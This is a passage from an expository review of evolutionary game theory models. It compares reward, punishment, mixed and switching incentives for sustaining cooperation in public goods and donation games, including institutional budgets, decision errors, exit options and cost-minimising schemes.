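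Without punishment, defectors displace cooperators, players who sit out displace defectors, and cooperators displace players who sit out. Punishment protects cooperators by lowering the payoffs of the defectors who would replace them. But players who sit out can also protect themselves by punishing cooperators, and defectors by punishing those who sit out. Each group then resists its own invader, and cooperators lose their special advantage. Punishment was about equally common against all three targets, at 37% to 41%. It also reduced payoffs without raising cooperation, so everyone would have gained by giving it up together, although any single strategy would have done worse by giving it up alone.

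Much of this antisocial punishment comes from players who refuse to play the game and then give up some of their own payoff to punish those who do, which is an odd assumption. But even without these players, in the compulsory version of the game, Rand and Nowak found that selection never favoured cooperation over defection and that defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type. Cooperation was high in some optional games, but mainly where the public good was very productive and punishment was too weak to matter much, with an average fine of 0.11 compared with 7.45 overall.

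*Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) extends the problem to populations divided into groups, the starting point for many earlier explanations of punishment. Each punisher's cost falls as punishers become more common in a group, because they share the work. This favours whichever kind of punishment is already widespread, so it can entrench punishment of cooperators as easily as punishment of defectors.

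Antisocial punishment does less damage if players can see which punishment pools exist before they choose. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) let players support a pool that punishes defectors, a pool that punishes cooperators, both or neither. When players had to choose without knowing which pools existed, pools that punish cooperators reduced cooperation by about six percentage points, although they never became common. When players could see the pools first, and had 65 strategies available, the population settled into a stable mixture in which a minority contributed to a pool against defectors and the rest cooperated only if such a pool was in place.

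The size of that minority follows from equal payoffs. With the same game and fee as in the pool punishment model above, a supporter earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. One supporter in a group of five is enough to create the pool, so a player who doesn't pay earns 2 whenever at least one of the other four does. If x is the share who don't pay,

$$2\,(1-x^4) = 1.3, \qquad x = 0.35^{1/4} \approx 0.77$$

About 23% of players support the pool, and 73% of groups have one. This arrangement works without punishing second-order free riders, even when participation is compulsory. Average income is 1.3, the same as in a population where everyone pays, because the players save as much on fees as they lose in groups with no supporter.

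Reputation can also direct peer punishment at defectors. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation is at stake, punishment becomes more responsible* describes a model by Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen in which players build a reputation for how they punish, and cooperation then evolves together with this kind of punishment. Interacting only with neighbours can also protect cooperators who punish. According to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), antisocial punishment makes sanctions ineffective. But in the spatial model of *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), defectors who don't punish form a layer around punishing cooperators and shield them from defectors who do. These non-punishing defectors are also second-order free riders, and their free riding helps cooperation in this model.

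Antisocial rewards, which go to defectors, are less of a threat when individuals give them. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, Pal and Hilbe (2022) studied a donor who may help and a recipient who may then reward cooperation, defection, both or neither. Donors know the recipient's rewarding habits with probability λ, and opportunistic donors withhold help from anyone they know doesn't reward cooperation. In their main example, receiving help adds 4 to the recipient's payoff and giving a reward subtracts 1. A recipient who stops rewarding therefore gains 1 but loses 4 with probability λ, so rewarding gives the higher payoff if λ is above one-quarter. Simulated populations of 100 learned to cooperate and to reward cooperation when λ was above this threshold, and did neither when it was below.

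The same calculation gives a threshold of one-third for Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak's game, far above the 10% in their illustration. Their conclusion that punishment works much better than reward therefore holds when reputations are weak. If players usually know how others will respond, reward can also sustain cooperation.

In Pal and Hilbe's model, players rarely gained by rewarding defectors, since they were better off keeping the money. Such rewards became common only when interactions were almost anonymous and players fairly often met others with the same strategy, so that defectors who rewarded defection got some of their rewards back.

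Reward funds are more vulnerable, because defectors can run a fund to reward each other. *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (2015) found that such funds don't undermine cooperation on a lattice, a grid on which players meet only their neighbours, as long as cooperators can reward each other too. In *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, Dos Santos and Peña (2017) tested whether this holds more generally, using a model with weak selection and players who mix their strategies. Larger reward funds made rewards for cooperators easier to sustain but harder to establish, and spatial structure sometimes hindered these rewards.

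## Institutional reward and punishment in large populations

An institution avoids the second-order free rider problem if nobody can refuse to pay for it. In the model of Dong and colleagues, every player must pay a standing fee C, so a group of n players contributes nC. The institution spends all of this money on that group at an efficiency of 1. It can fund rewards, punishments or both, and it splits the money for each equally among the players it targets.

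Unlike in Duong and Han's model, reward and punishment here produce different levels of cooperation. The total incentive is fixed and divided among its targets, so each reward is large when cooperators are rare, and each punishment is large when defectors are rare.

### Where the two thresholds come from

In a group of four with a fee of 0.25, the institution has 1 unit to spend. A lone cooperator receives the whole unit, while four cooperators receive 0.25 each. To find the average, let x be the share of cooperators in the population. A random group contains nx cooperators on average, and the institution pays out nC unless the group has no cooperators at all, which happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Dividing the average payout by the average number of cooperators gives the average reward. The same steps with defectors give the average punishment:

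$$s_{\text{reward}} = C\,\frac{1-(1-x)^n}{x}, \qquad s_{\text{punish}} = C\,\frac{1-x^n}{1-x}$$

According to the replicator equations in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019), cooperators spread when this impact exceeds the payoff gap g and decline when it is smaller. The average reward falls from nC when cooperators are very rare to C when everybody cooperates. The average punishment rises from C when everybody defects to nC when defectors are very rare. Both incentives therefore have the same two thresholds.

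If C is below g/n, even a lone target's incentive is smaller than the gap, and everybody ends up defecting. If C is above g, the incentive outweighs the gap even when the whole group shares it, and everybody ends up cooperating. Between g/n and g, the outcome depends on the type of incentive:

- A reward is big enough to attract the first cooperators but too thinly spread to hold the last ones. Cooperators increase when rare and decrease when common, so the population settles at a stable mixture.
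- A punishment is too thinly spread to deter a crowd of defectors but big enough to deter a few. Full defection and full cooperation are both stable, and the starting point decides between them.

With n = 4, c = 1 and r = 2, the gap is 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.125 and 0.5. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) allows for other efficiencies, which divide both thresholds. A punishment that takes 3 from defectors for each unit spent would have thresholds of about 0.04 and 0.17. Larger groups also lower the first threshold, because the whole group's fund goes to punishing a lone defector. With ten players and the same r, the gap g rises to 0.8, but the first threshold, g/n, falls to 0.08.

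### What a fee of 0.25 buys

At C = 0.25 the incentive has to be twice the fee to match the gap of 0.5. For both schemes this leads to the same equation,

$$1 + y + y^2 + y^3 = 2, \qquad y \approx 0.54$$

where y is the share of defectors under reward and the share of cooperators under punishment. Reward therefore settles at about 46% cooperators. Under punishment, 54% cooperators is the dividing line, above which cooperation takes over and below which it dies out.

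Cooperators and defectors earn the same at the reward mixture, so a defector's payoff is also the population average. A defector gains 0.5 from each cooperator among its three co-players, or 0.68 on average, and pays the fee of 0.25, for a net payoff of 0.43. Under punishment with full cooperation, everyone earns 1 from the game and pays the fee, for a net payoff of 0.75. If punishment fails, everyone defects, pays the fee and loses another 0.25 to punishment, so the average payoff is −0.5, compared with 0 with no institution.

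A mixed scheme can do better. Suppose the institution spends a share α of its budget on reward. In a group that would otherwise cooperate fully, a lone defector gives up a reward of αC and bears the entire punishment fund, (1 − α)nC. Full cooperation is stable if the two together exceed the gap:

$$\alpha C + (1-\alpha)nC > g$$

At C = 0.25 this holds as long as α is below 2/3. Only the punishment part of the fee is lost when everybody cooperates, so the average payoff is 1 − (1 − α)C, which approaches 0.92 as α approaches 2/3. Dong and colleagues single out this mix as the best constant scheme for intermediate fees. (They report fitness, which with their settings is half the payoff plus a half, so the ranking is the same.)

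However, the 0.92 is a limit, and it is fragile. The table shows where populations end up at C = 0.25 from different starting points.

| Use of the budget | Starting share of cooperators | Final share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on reward | any | 46% | 0.43 |
| All on punishment | above 54% | 100% | 0.75 |
| All on punishment | below 54% | 0% | −0.50 |
| Half on each | above 72% | 100% | 0.88 |
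| Half on each | below 72% | 28% | −0.01 |
| 65% on reward | above 96% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 65% on reward | below 96% | 39% | 0.19 |

Each shift towards reward raises the payoff of full cooperation but makes it harder to reach. With 65% of incentive spending on reward, a population that starts at 90% cooperators loses most of them and ends up with less than half the payoff that reward alone would have given it. When reward's share reaches 2/3, full cooperation no longer holds against even a few defectors.

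The case for combining reward and punishment is much stronger at higher fees. At C = 0.35, the best share for reward is 6/7. With that share, cooperators outperform defectors from any starting mix of the two, so the population reaches full cooperation and an average payoff of 0.95. Reward alone at the same fee leaves a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

### Cheap punishment, generous reward

When the institution uses punishment and everyone cooperates, the whole fee is lost, so the average payoff is 1 − C. The best punishment budget is therefore just above g/n, where the payoff is just under 0.875.

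The fee for a reward goes back to the players as long as their group contains a cooperator. Raising the fee C therefore costs the population almost nothing and increases the share of cooperators, so the average payoff rises until C reaches g, when everybody cooperates and earns 1. The payoff stays at 1 for any larger fee, whereas under punishment a fee of 1 would use up the entire gain from cooperation.

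The cooperative outcome under punishment has a higher payoff than the mixture under reward for fees between 0.125 and about 0.34, and a lower payoff above that. Below 0.125, neither scheme produces any cooperation, and players lose the fee under reward and twice the fee under punishment, so they would be better off with no institution.

The advice to keep spending on punishment low has the same problem as the best mix. At a fee of 0.13, punishment protects cooperation only if more than 97% of the population already cooperates. The budget that gives the highest payoff under full cooperation is also the least able to establish it.

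### What errors do

The results change when players make decision errors, which Dong and colleagues model as random changes of strategy in a replicator-mutator equation. These are different from an institution's mistakes about who cooperated. With decision errors, a few defectors are always present, so no scheme can hold the population at full cooperation.

At an error rate of 0.01 and a fee of 0.25, punishment still works fairly well. A population that starts above about 55% cooperators stays near 98%, with an average payoff of 0.71, compared with 0.44 under reward. The mix with 2/3 on reward falls to about 41% cooperators and a payoff of 0.23. Dong and colleagues find that, at this error rate, reward still does best at small and large fees, with punishment or a mixture best in between.

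At an error rate of 0.1, punishment at this fee no longer sustains a cooperative outcome. Errors keep adding defectors, which spreads the punishment over more people, so each defector is punished less and more players defect. The population settles at about 37% cooperators wherever it starts, with an average payoff of −0.12. With no institution, errors alone would keep 16% cooperating, for an average payoff of 0.16. Under reward, defection does not spread in this way, because each player who defects by mistake leaves a larger reward for the remaining cooperators. The population settles at 48% cooperators with an average payoff of 0.46, slightly more than reward gives without errors.

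Dong and colleagues find that at this error rate reward gives the highest average payoff at every fee they consider, from 0 to 1. The result holds for groups of three to ten players and for r between 1.6 and 3. However, punishment produces more cooperation than reward once the fee exceeds about 0.27. At a fee of 0.5, punishment yields 93% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.30, compared with 71% and 0.70 under reward.

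A constant mix of reward and punishment never produces the most cooperation under errors of this size. Its impact is a weighted average of the two incentives' impacts, so one of them alone is always at least as strong. Reward is stronger when fewer than half of the players cooperate and punishment is stronger when more than half do, so Chen and colleagues propose switching from reward to punishment.

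Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, prove part of this. They allow errors in copying as well as random changes of strategy, and show that the population never has more than four resting points, whatever the group size. They also prove that, for sufficiently large budgets, more than half of the population cooperates in a stable state, and that punishment gives the most cooperation, a mixture less, and reward the least. They do not compare payoffs, so their ranking doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues' conclusion in favour of reward. With copying errors, their equation can push the share of cooperators below zero in a population of defectors, because the model treats payoff as a rate of reproduction and punished defectors can have negative payoffs.

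### How much is the fee and how much the errors

Dong and colleagues' case against punishment has two parts, which can be separated by changing one at a time. The table compares the standing fee with an outside budget spent only when there is somebody to reward or punish, which is how Nguyen and colleagues count costs. The cooperation level is the same under both. The entries are average payoffs for groups of four, after subtracting the institution's spending. The figures for punishment at C = 0.25 without errors assume that cooperators initially make up more than 54% of the population.

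| Scheme | C = 0.25, no errors | C = 0.5, no errors | C = 1, no errors | C = 0.25, errors 0.1 | C = 0.5, errors 0.1 | C = 1, errors 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, standing fee | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Reward, paid when used | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Punishment, standing fee | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Punishment, paid when used | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.12 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

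When there are no errors, the standing fee is the only argument against punishment. Without the fee, punishment matches or beats reward at all three budgets, provided cooperation gets started.

With errors, how much the standing fee contributes to punishment's disadvantage depends on the size of the budget. At C = 0.25 the method of payment makes almost no difference, because nearly every group contains a defector and the institution spends its money either way, so errors alone explain why punishment does badly. At C = 0.5 punishment trails reward by 0.40 under the standing fee but by only about 0.04 when the institution pays as it goes, so the fee accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the gap. At C = 1 the fee still accounts for most of the gap, but a clear gap of 0.12 remains without it, because each punishment now costs a lot and errors keep producing people to punish.

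Returning unused fees to the players also changes how reward and punishment compare. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) consider an institution that refunds the fee whenever a group has no defectors. A player who defects in an otherwise cooperative group then loses the refund as well as paying the penalty, which strengthens the deterrent. In Dong and colleagues' game without errors, the refund would lower the first threshold from 0.125 to 0.1. At an error rate of 0.1 and C = 0.5, it would raise cooperation under punishment to about 95% and the average payoff to about 0.75, compared with 0.70 under reward. At C = 1, reward would again give the higher average payoff, 0.87 compared with 0.80.

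Dong and colleagues tested several variants of their model, including different efficiencies and a rule that punishes or rewards only one player per group. Reward stayed ahead of punishment at intermediate and large error rates in all of them, but none of the variants refunds unused fees. Their conclusion that reward outperforms punishment at every budget therefore holds for an institution whose running costs are the same whether or not anyone defects, such as a salaried police force. It is less certain for an institution that can refund unused fees.

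### When players can stay out of the game

Punishment's weakness in these models is that it is hard to establish. Sasaki and colleagues' main result is that the option not to participate, which helps peer and pool punishment become established, also helps institutional punishment do so.

These models use a slightly different public goods game, in which each contribution benefits only the other participants, so the payoff gap between defecting and cooperating is c before incentives. Players choose whether to pay an entrance cost and join. Those who stay out earn 0, and the game needs at least two participants. In the basic version, the institution has a budget of I per participant, separate from the entrance cost. The illustrations use groups of up to five, c = 1, r = 3 and an entrance cost of 0.5. Full cooperation then gives each participant 1.5, and full defection gives −0.5 before any punishment.

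If everybody has to take part, the thresholds are c/n = 0.2 and c = 1. With a budget of 0.25, punishment leads to full cooperation only if more than about 89% of players cooperate at the start. With the option to stay out, the same budget leads to full cooperation from any starting point, in these steps:

1. When everybody defects, each participant pays 0.5 to enter, gets nothing from the pot and loses 0.25 in punishment. Staying out is better, so players leave.
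2. When almost everybody stays out, defectors have nobody to exploit. If a few cooperators happen to join at the same time, each of them earns 1.5, and players who had stayed out start to copy them.
3. Cooperators fill the population and groups reach full size. Without punishment, a defector would now earn 2.5 against the cooperators' 1.5. Defectors would spread, players would leave again, and the cycle would return to its beginning.
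4. With punishment, a lone defector in a group of five bears the whole fund of 1.25. Defecting saves only 1, so the defector earns 1.25 while the cooperators earn 1.5. Defectors cannot get back in, and the cycle stops at full cooperation.

Not every attempt reaches full cooperation. The fund grows with the number of participants, and in a group of two it is only 0.5, which is not enough to deter a defector. If defectors arrive while groups are still small, cooperation collapses and players stop participating again. Non-participation is not stable, because small random changes keep producing new attempts, but similar changes cannot dislodge full cooperation once the population reaches it. Sasaki and colleagues warn that the population may swing violently between the three strategies before it settles.

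Sasaki worked out every case of this model in 2013. For groups of more than two, there is at most one equilibrium in which cooperators, defectors and non-participants coexist, and it is always unstable, so no lasting mixture of the three can prevent cooperation. A population therefore ends up cooperating whenever the penalty is large enough to make full cooperation stable under compulsory participation. Larger penalties make the early steps towards cooperation easier. When the penalty exceeds c/2, defectors lose even in groups of two, provided enough of the participants cooperate. At a budget of 0.7, 43% of participants must cooperate.

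An institution that wants to guarantee cooperation from any starting point needs a budget of 1 per player if participation is compulsory, but anything above 0.2 is enough if players can stay out. In general, the option to stay out divides the required budget by n. It also removes the problem with cheap punishment described above, because the cheapest stable punishment is now one that populations actually reach. If participants fund the institution themselves, the payoff under full cooperation is 1.5 − I, so the best budget is still just above 0.2, and refunding unused fees removes the loss.

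The option to leave helps reward very little. Reward falls short when cooperators are so common that each one's share of the budget no longer offsets the advantage of defecting, but participants are then earning well and nobody wants to leave. Full cooperation still requires a budget of 1. At a budget of 0.25, compulsory participation gives about 11% cooperators and an average payoff of −0.16. When players may leave, they all do, so the average payoff rises to 0 and cooperation disappears. Above a budget of about 0.28, the population reaches the same mixture of cooperators and defectors with or without the option.

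Sasaki and colleagues checked that the result survives several changes, including a cap on individual penalties and a game like Dong and colleagues', in which contributors get back part of their own contribution. Two assumptions matter more, that errors are small and rare and that anyone who joins also submits to the institution. An error rate of 0.1 would keep defectors in the population, and the model doesn't show what an exit option would do then. If paying for the punishment is voluntary, the exit option alone leaves the endless cycles found in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*.

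Some experimental evidence also goes against the prediction that exit helps punishment most. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, ran a modified public goods game with and without the option to leave. Punishment raised cooperation more than reward when players could not leave, but reward had the stronger effect when they could. They suggest that combining exit with rewards leads people to expect better behaviour from others and higher payoffs from cooperating. The model leaves out this mechanism, since its players form no expectations and only copy whoever is earning more.

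## Models that minimise what the institution spends

The models above calculate how much cooperation a given budget produces. An institution may instead need a certain level of cooperation and want to spend as little as possible to achieve it. The Anh Han and Long Tran-Thanh set out this problem for finite populations in 2018 and explored it numerically. Duong and Han then solved much of it exactly for the donation game and the public goods game.

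In one model, an outside institution spends θ on each player it targets, which changes that player's payoff by s = aθ. The institution chooses θ to minimise its expected total spending while keeping the long-run share of cooperators at or above a target w.

### Adding up the bill

Suppose that i of the N players cooperate. At each step one player compares payoffs with another, so the number of cooperators rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. It rises with probability

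$$\frac{N-i}{N}\cdot\frac{i}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-g)}}$$

The first two factors give the chance that a defector compares itself with a cooperator, and the third is the chance that the defector then copies the cooperator. Reversing the sign of s − g gives the probability of a fall in the number of cooperators. Eventually everyone plays the same strategy, and nothing changes until the next mutant appears. This process is an absorbing Markov chain, because each step depends only on the current state and some states, once reached, are never left.

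The bill covers a single episode, which is equally likely to start with a lone cooperator or a lone defector. Its cost depends on $v_i$, the expected number of steps that the population spends with i cooperators. Let U be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one mixed state to another in a single step. The k-th power of U gives the same probabilities for k steps, so adding up all the powers gives the expected number of visits to each state:

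$$I + U + U^2 + \dots = (I-U)^{-1}$$

Averaging over the two starting points gives $v_i$, and the expected bills are

$$E_{\text{reward}} = \theta\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} i\,v_i, \qquad E_{\text{punish}} = \theta\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(N-i)\,v_i$$

When the impact exactly matches the gap, $v_i = N^2/(i(N-i))$. A population of 100 then spends about 101 steps with a single cooperator, about 101 with a single defector, and only 4 with an even split. Rewarding costs almost nothing when there is one cooperator and nearly the maximum when there is one defector, while punishing does the opposite, so the two schemes cost the same overall. Duong and Han prove that reward is cheaper when the impact is below the gap and punishment is cheaper when it is above. A weak incentive leaves cooperators scarce for most of the episode, which keeps the cost of rewarding them low.

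### The smallest sufficient spend

Setting the cooperation formula for rare mutations equal to the target w and solving for the spend gives

$$\theta = \frac{1}{a}\left[g + \frac{\ln\left(w/(1-w)\right)}{\beta(N-1)}\right]$$

The first term closes the payoff gap. The second is a safety margin, needed because players sometimes copy someone who earns less. Take the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, 100 players, β = 1, an efficiency of 1 and a target of 90% cooperation. The gap is 1.020 and the margin 0.022, so the institution has to spend about 1.04 per target. Raising the target to 99% adds only another 0.024. An efficiency of 0.5 doubles the spend to 2.08. (In their paper on institutional reward and punishment, Nguyen and colleagues print a version that divides only the margin by a, which is a slip.)

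The margin is much larger when β is small and payoffs barely influence copying. At β = 0.01 it is 2.22, more than twice the gap, and the required spend is 3.24. At β = 10 the margin is 0.002. For targets above one-half, the required spend falls as β rises under Duong and Han's formula, although they write that it increases.

At a spend of 1.04, an average episode lasts about 1,030 steps. Rewarding costs about 54,200 and punishing about 53,500, so punishment is just over 1% cheaper. Even with infinitely strong selection, it would save only about 16% at the same spend.

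These totals leave out spending between episodes, when the population is uniform. At a cooperation level of 90%, everybody cooperates for nine-tenths of that time, during which a rewarding institution that keeps its promises pays 104 per step. A punishing institution pays 104 per step in the remaining tenth, when everybody defects. If a new mutant appears once every 10,000 steps on average, the wait adds about 940,000 to the cost of rewarding and 104,000 to the cost of punishing. The two schemes therefore cost nearly the same only while the population is changing.

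### When a larger incentive costs less

It seems obvious that the bill should rise with θ. But an incentive close to the gap makes the two strategies almost equally profitable, so the number of cooperators drifts up and down for a long time while the institution keeps paying. A larger incentive costs more per step and ends the episode sooner. In a large population playing the donation game, the bill is roughly proportional to

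$$\theta\left(1+e^{-\beta|\theta-c|}\right)$$

The bracketed term is 2 when the incentive equals the cost of cooperating, and it falls towards 1 as the incentive rises above or drops below that cost.

When β is small, the bracket changes slowly and the institution's total cost rises steadily with θ, so the smallest sufficient θ also minimises the cost. Above a critical value of β, the cost rises, falls and then rises again as θ increases, a change that Duong and Han call a phase transition. With b = 1.8 and c = 1, they put the critical value for rewards at about 5.75 in a population of three and 3.04 in a population of 50.

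Above the critical value, the institution has to compare the smallest sufficient spend with the spend at the bottom of the dip. In Duong and Han's example with three players and β = 10, the cheapest way to reach 25% cooperation is the smallest sufficient spend, 1.85, while the cheapest way to reach 70% is the spend at the dip, 2.16. With 100 players, β = 10 and the 90% target, the smallest sufficient reward is 1.02 and costs about 53,200 per episode. A reward of 1.26 costs about 42,100, a fifth less, and makes full cooperation almost permanent.

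An institution that only tries to save money can therefore err by setting incentives too low. The cheapest incentive is also not necessarily best for the players, since Nguyen and colleagues find a systematic gap between the incentive that minimises cost and the one that maximises welfare.

### First carrot, then stick

An institution that can both reward and punish should be able to save money by switching between the two, because rewarding costs little when cooperators are rare and punishing costs little when defectors are rare. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Pamela Oliver's work in the 1980s on incentives for collective action. If an arts fund needs donations from only 5% of the population, it can print the donors' names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95% would be absurd.

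The institution has a fixed budget per group and divides it between rewards and punishments according to the current share of cooperators, x. The best division follows from the two average impacts derived in the previous section. In the four-player game with 10% cooperators, each unit of budget per head gives a cooperator about 3.4 as a reward or takes about 1.1 from a defector as a punishment. With 90% cooperators, a reward gives about 1.1 and a punishment takes about 3.4. Since a mixture is never stronger than the better incentive alone, the best policy is to reward up to some share of cooperators and then switch abruptly to punishment.

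If reward and punishment are equally efficient, the switch from reward to punishment comes when 50% of the population cooperates, whatever the budget and the multiplication factor r. If punishment is more efficient, the switch comes at a lower share of cooperators. In groups of five, with punishment 1.5 times as efficient as reward, it comes at about 38%.

Switching also reduces the budget needed to guarantee full cooperation. In the four-player game, a budget of 0.25 per head is slightly too small, because rewards raise cooperation to only 46%, short of the 54% at which punishment could bring about full cooperation. The switching policy always uses the stronger incentive, whose impact is smallest at the switching point. Each unit of budget per head changes payoffs by 1.875 at that point, so the budget per head has to exceed 0.5/1.875, or about 0.27. Reward or punishment alone needs 0.5 to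 guarantee full cooperation from any starting point.

Chen and colleagues calculated the cumulative cost of establishing full cooperation from a single cooperator, and of recovering it after a single defector appears. Punishing costs the same as rewarding to establish cooperation, or slightly more, and the switching policy costs substantially less than either. For recovery, switching costs about the same as punishing, while rewarding costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much. For example, in a population of 10,000, a random group of five has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing the one defector, so a punishing institution pays in one group out of 2,000 while a rewarding institution pays in all of them. The ratio grows in proportion to the population. All three policies take a similar time to establish and to recover cooperation, so speed doesn't explain the savings.

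The result held under several variations, including errors by players and by the institution, but it assumes that the institution can observe how many people currently cooperate.

### Choosing the cheaper option

Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, bring the same idea into the finite-population model. Their institution counts the cooperators at each step, then either rewards all of them or punishes all the defectors, whichever is cheaper. For an impact of s, the step costs

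$$s\cdot\min\left(\frac{i}{a},\ \frac{N-i}{\hat a}\right)$$

The switch comes when the share of cooperators reaches a/(a + â), which is 50% at equal efficiencies and 40% when punishment is 1.5 times as efficient, close to the 38% above. Chen and colleagues hold the budget fixed and make the push towards cooperation as strong as possible, whereas here the impact on payoffs is the same whichever incentive the institution uses. Players therefore behave exactly as they would under reward or punishment alone, and only the institution's spending changes.

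Duong and colleagues prove that this rule never costs more than reward or punishment alone. It costs less than either unless one incentive is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other (99 times in a population of 100). The institution then always uses the more efficient incentive, so the rule costs the same as that incentive alone.

The table gives the expected cost of one episode for 100 players in the donation game, with a target of 90% and all efficiencies equal to 1.

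| Selection intensity β | Spend per target | Reward only | Punishment only | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.24 (smallest sufficient) | 168,500 | 166,300 | 44,400 |
| 1 | 1.04 (smallest sufficient) | 54,200 | 53,500 | 14,300 |
| 10 | 1.02 (smallest sufficient) | 53,200 | 52,500 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 1.26 (near the dip) | 42,100 | 35,700 | 9,500 |

A combined scheme that uses whichever of reward and punishment is cheaper costs about three-quarters less than a single incentive. With 100 players, the population spends most of an episode near full cooperation or full defection, where one incentive has a single target and the other has 99. The saving grows with population size N, because the cost of a single incentive grows as N² ln N and the cost of the combined scheme only as N². At the gap, the combined scheme saves 73% with 100 players and 81% with 1,000.

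The combined scheme is also the only one of the three for which the calculated cost includes everything the institution spends. Under this scheme, the institution spends nothing once the whole population uses one strategy, because there is nobody to reward when everybody defects and nobody to punish when everybody cooperates. For the other two schemes, the calculation leaves out spending in these uniform populations. Duong and colleagues justify this by saying that they are describing an intermediate period, long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for the next mutant to appear.

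### Paying only while cooperators are scarce

An institution could also stop paying once cooperation is common enough. Han and Tran-Thanh considered schemes that reward cooperators only while there are at most t of them, and found a wide range of thresholds that cost less than paying at every stage. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation*, analyse these schemes mathematically. The smallest sufficient spend becomes

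$$\theta = \frac{1}{a\,t}\left[(N-1)\,g + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{w}{1-w}\right]$$

The long-run cooperation level depends on the cooperators' advantage summed over all the mixed states. An institution that pays in fewer states must therefore pay more in each to reach the same level. In the running example with β = 1, the required reward is 1.04 if the institution always pays, 2.06 if it stops at 50 cooperators, and 103 if it pays only a lone cooperator.

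For t = 1, Duong and colleagues prove that the institution's cost rises with the size of the reward at every selection intensity, so the smallest sufficient reward is the cheapest. Their numerical results for populations of three and four show the same pattern for every threshold below N − 1. The cost dips only when the institution pays at every stage.

They also find that, with t = 1 and a reward larger than the gap, the expected cost tends to infinity as selection strengthens. The reward saves a lone cooperator from extinction. As soon as a second cooperator appears, the payments stop, defection has the higher payoff again, and the population falls back to one cooperator. This cycle can repeat almost for ever, and the institution pays each time.

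Higher thresholds have the same problem. With t = 50 and β = 1, the population hovers around 50 cooperators for more than 10²² steps on average before it becomes uniform. At β = 0.01, players respond so weakly to payoffs that chance easily carries the population past the threshold. Stopping at 50 then cuts the expected cost of rewarding from about 168,500 to about 95,400, even though each reward is twice as large. Whether an institution saves money by stopping early depends on β, which it would have to estimate from people's behaviour. The long-run cooperation level is 90% in all of these cases, so it cannot be used to predict whether stopping early will save money.

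### Steering at the lowest cost

The institutions so far choose a fixed payment and at most decide when to make it. Shengxian Wang, Xiaojie Chen and Attila Szolnoki let the payment itself vary continuously in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*. They apply optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system at the lowest cost, to the replicator equation for the public goods game. The institution has a budget of u per head, and the quantity to minimise is

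$$J = \int_0^{t_f}\frac{(nu)^2}{2}\,dt$$

where the end time $t_f$ is whenever the population reaches the target share of cooperators. The optimal budgets turn out to be

$$u_{\text{reward}} = 2g\,\frac{x}{1-(1-x)^n}, \qquad u_{\text{punish}} = 2g\,\frac{1-x}{1-x^n}$$

The fractions in these formulas only cancel the effect of dividing the money among its targets. Under either formula, the average impact on payoffs is exactly 2g at every moment. Cooperators then have an advantage of g, equal in size to their disadvantage without incentives, and they spread along the same path at the same speed under both formulas.

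The best impact, s, is twice the gap, g, because this minimises the cost per unit of progress. At any given share of cooperators, the cost per unit of time is proportional to s² and the speed of progress to s − g, so the cost per unit of progress is proportional to s²/(s − g), which is lowest at s = 2g. This result depends on squaring the budget. If the cost were the total money spent, the cost per unit of progress would be proportional to s/(s − g), which keeps falling as s grows, so the cheapest plan would be the largest and shortest burst of payments the institution could manage.

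In the paper's example, n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, so the gap is 0.4. The optimal reward budget rises from 0.16 per head when cooperators are very rare to 0.8 when everybody cooperates, while the optimal punishment budget falls from 0.8 to 0.16. Raising the share of cooperators from 50% to 99% costs 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with punishments. Both costs are lower than under the two other payment plans tried for comparison. Punishment is cheaper from almost every starting point, and Wang, Chen and Szolnoki argue that this explains why human societies prefer it.

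The difference between rewards and punishments looks larger in this example than it is, for two reasons. First, squaring penalises the large budgets that rewards need near the end. Along the same path, the plain sum of money is about 39 per group for rewards and 13 for punishments, a ratio of three instead of nine. Second, the example covers only the half of the transition that suits punishment. The formulas mirror each other, so on the squared measure, taking the population from 1% to 50% cooperators costs 7.79 with rewards and 68.57 with punishments. Going from 1% to 99% costs about 76 with either incentive alone, but would cost about 16 if the institution rewarded up to the halfway point and punished after it.

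The comparison also leaves out spending after the population reaches its target. From then on, keeping everyone cooperating takes a reward budget of at least g = 0.4 per head, but a punishment budget of only g/n = 0.08.

### Threats that people obey

Scholars of law and economics reached the same conclusions without evolutionary models. In *Carrots vs. Sticks* (2017), Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that a promise of $100 and a threat of a $100 fine both persuade someone to make an effort that costs them $99. But a ruler pays the reward when people comply and carries out the punishment when they don't. If applying either incentive costs the same and the ruler makes no mistakes, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half the people comply, and punishments are cheaper when more than half do. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest credit this rule to Donald Wittman, who proposed it in 1984. When the costs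 differ, the rule weights the people who comply by the cost of a reward and those who don't by the cost of a punishment, which makes it the same as the cheaper-option rule in Duong and colleagues' 2023 paper.

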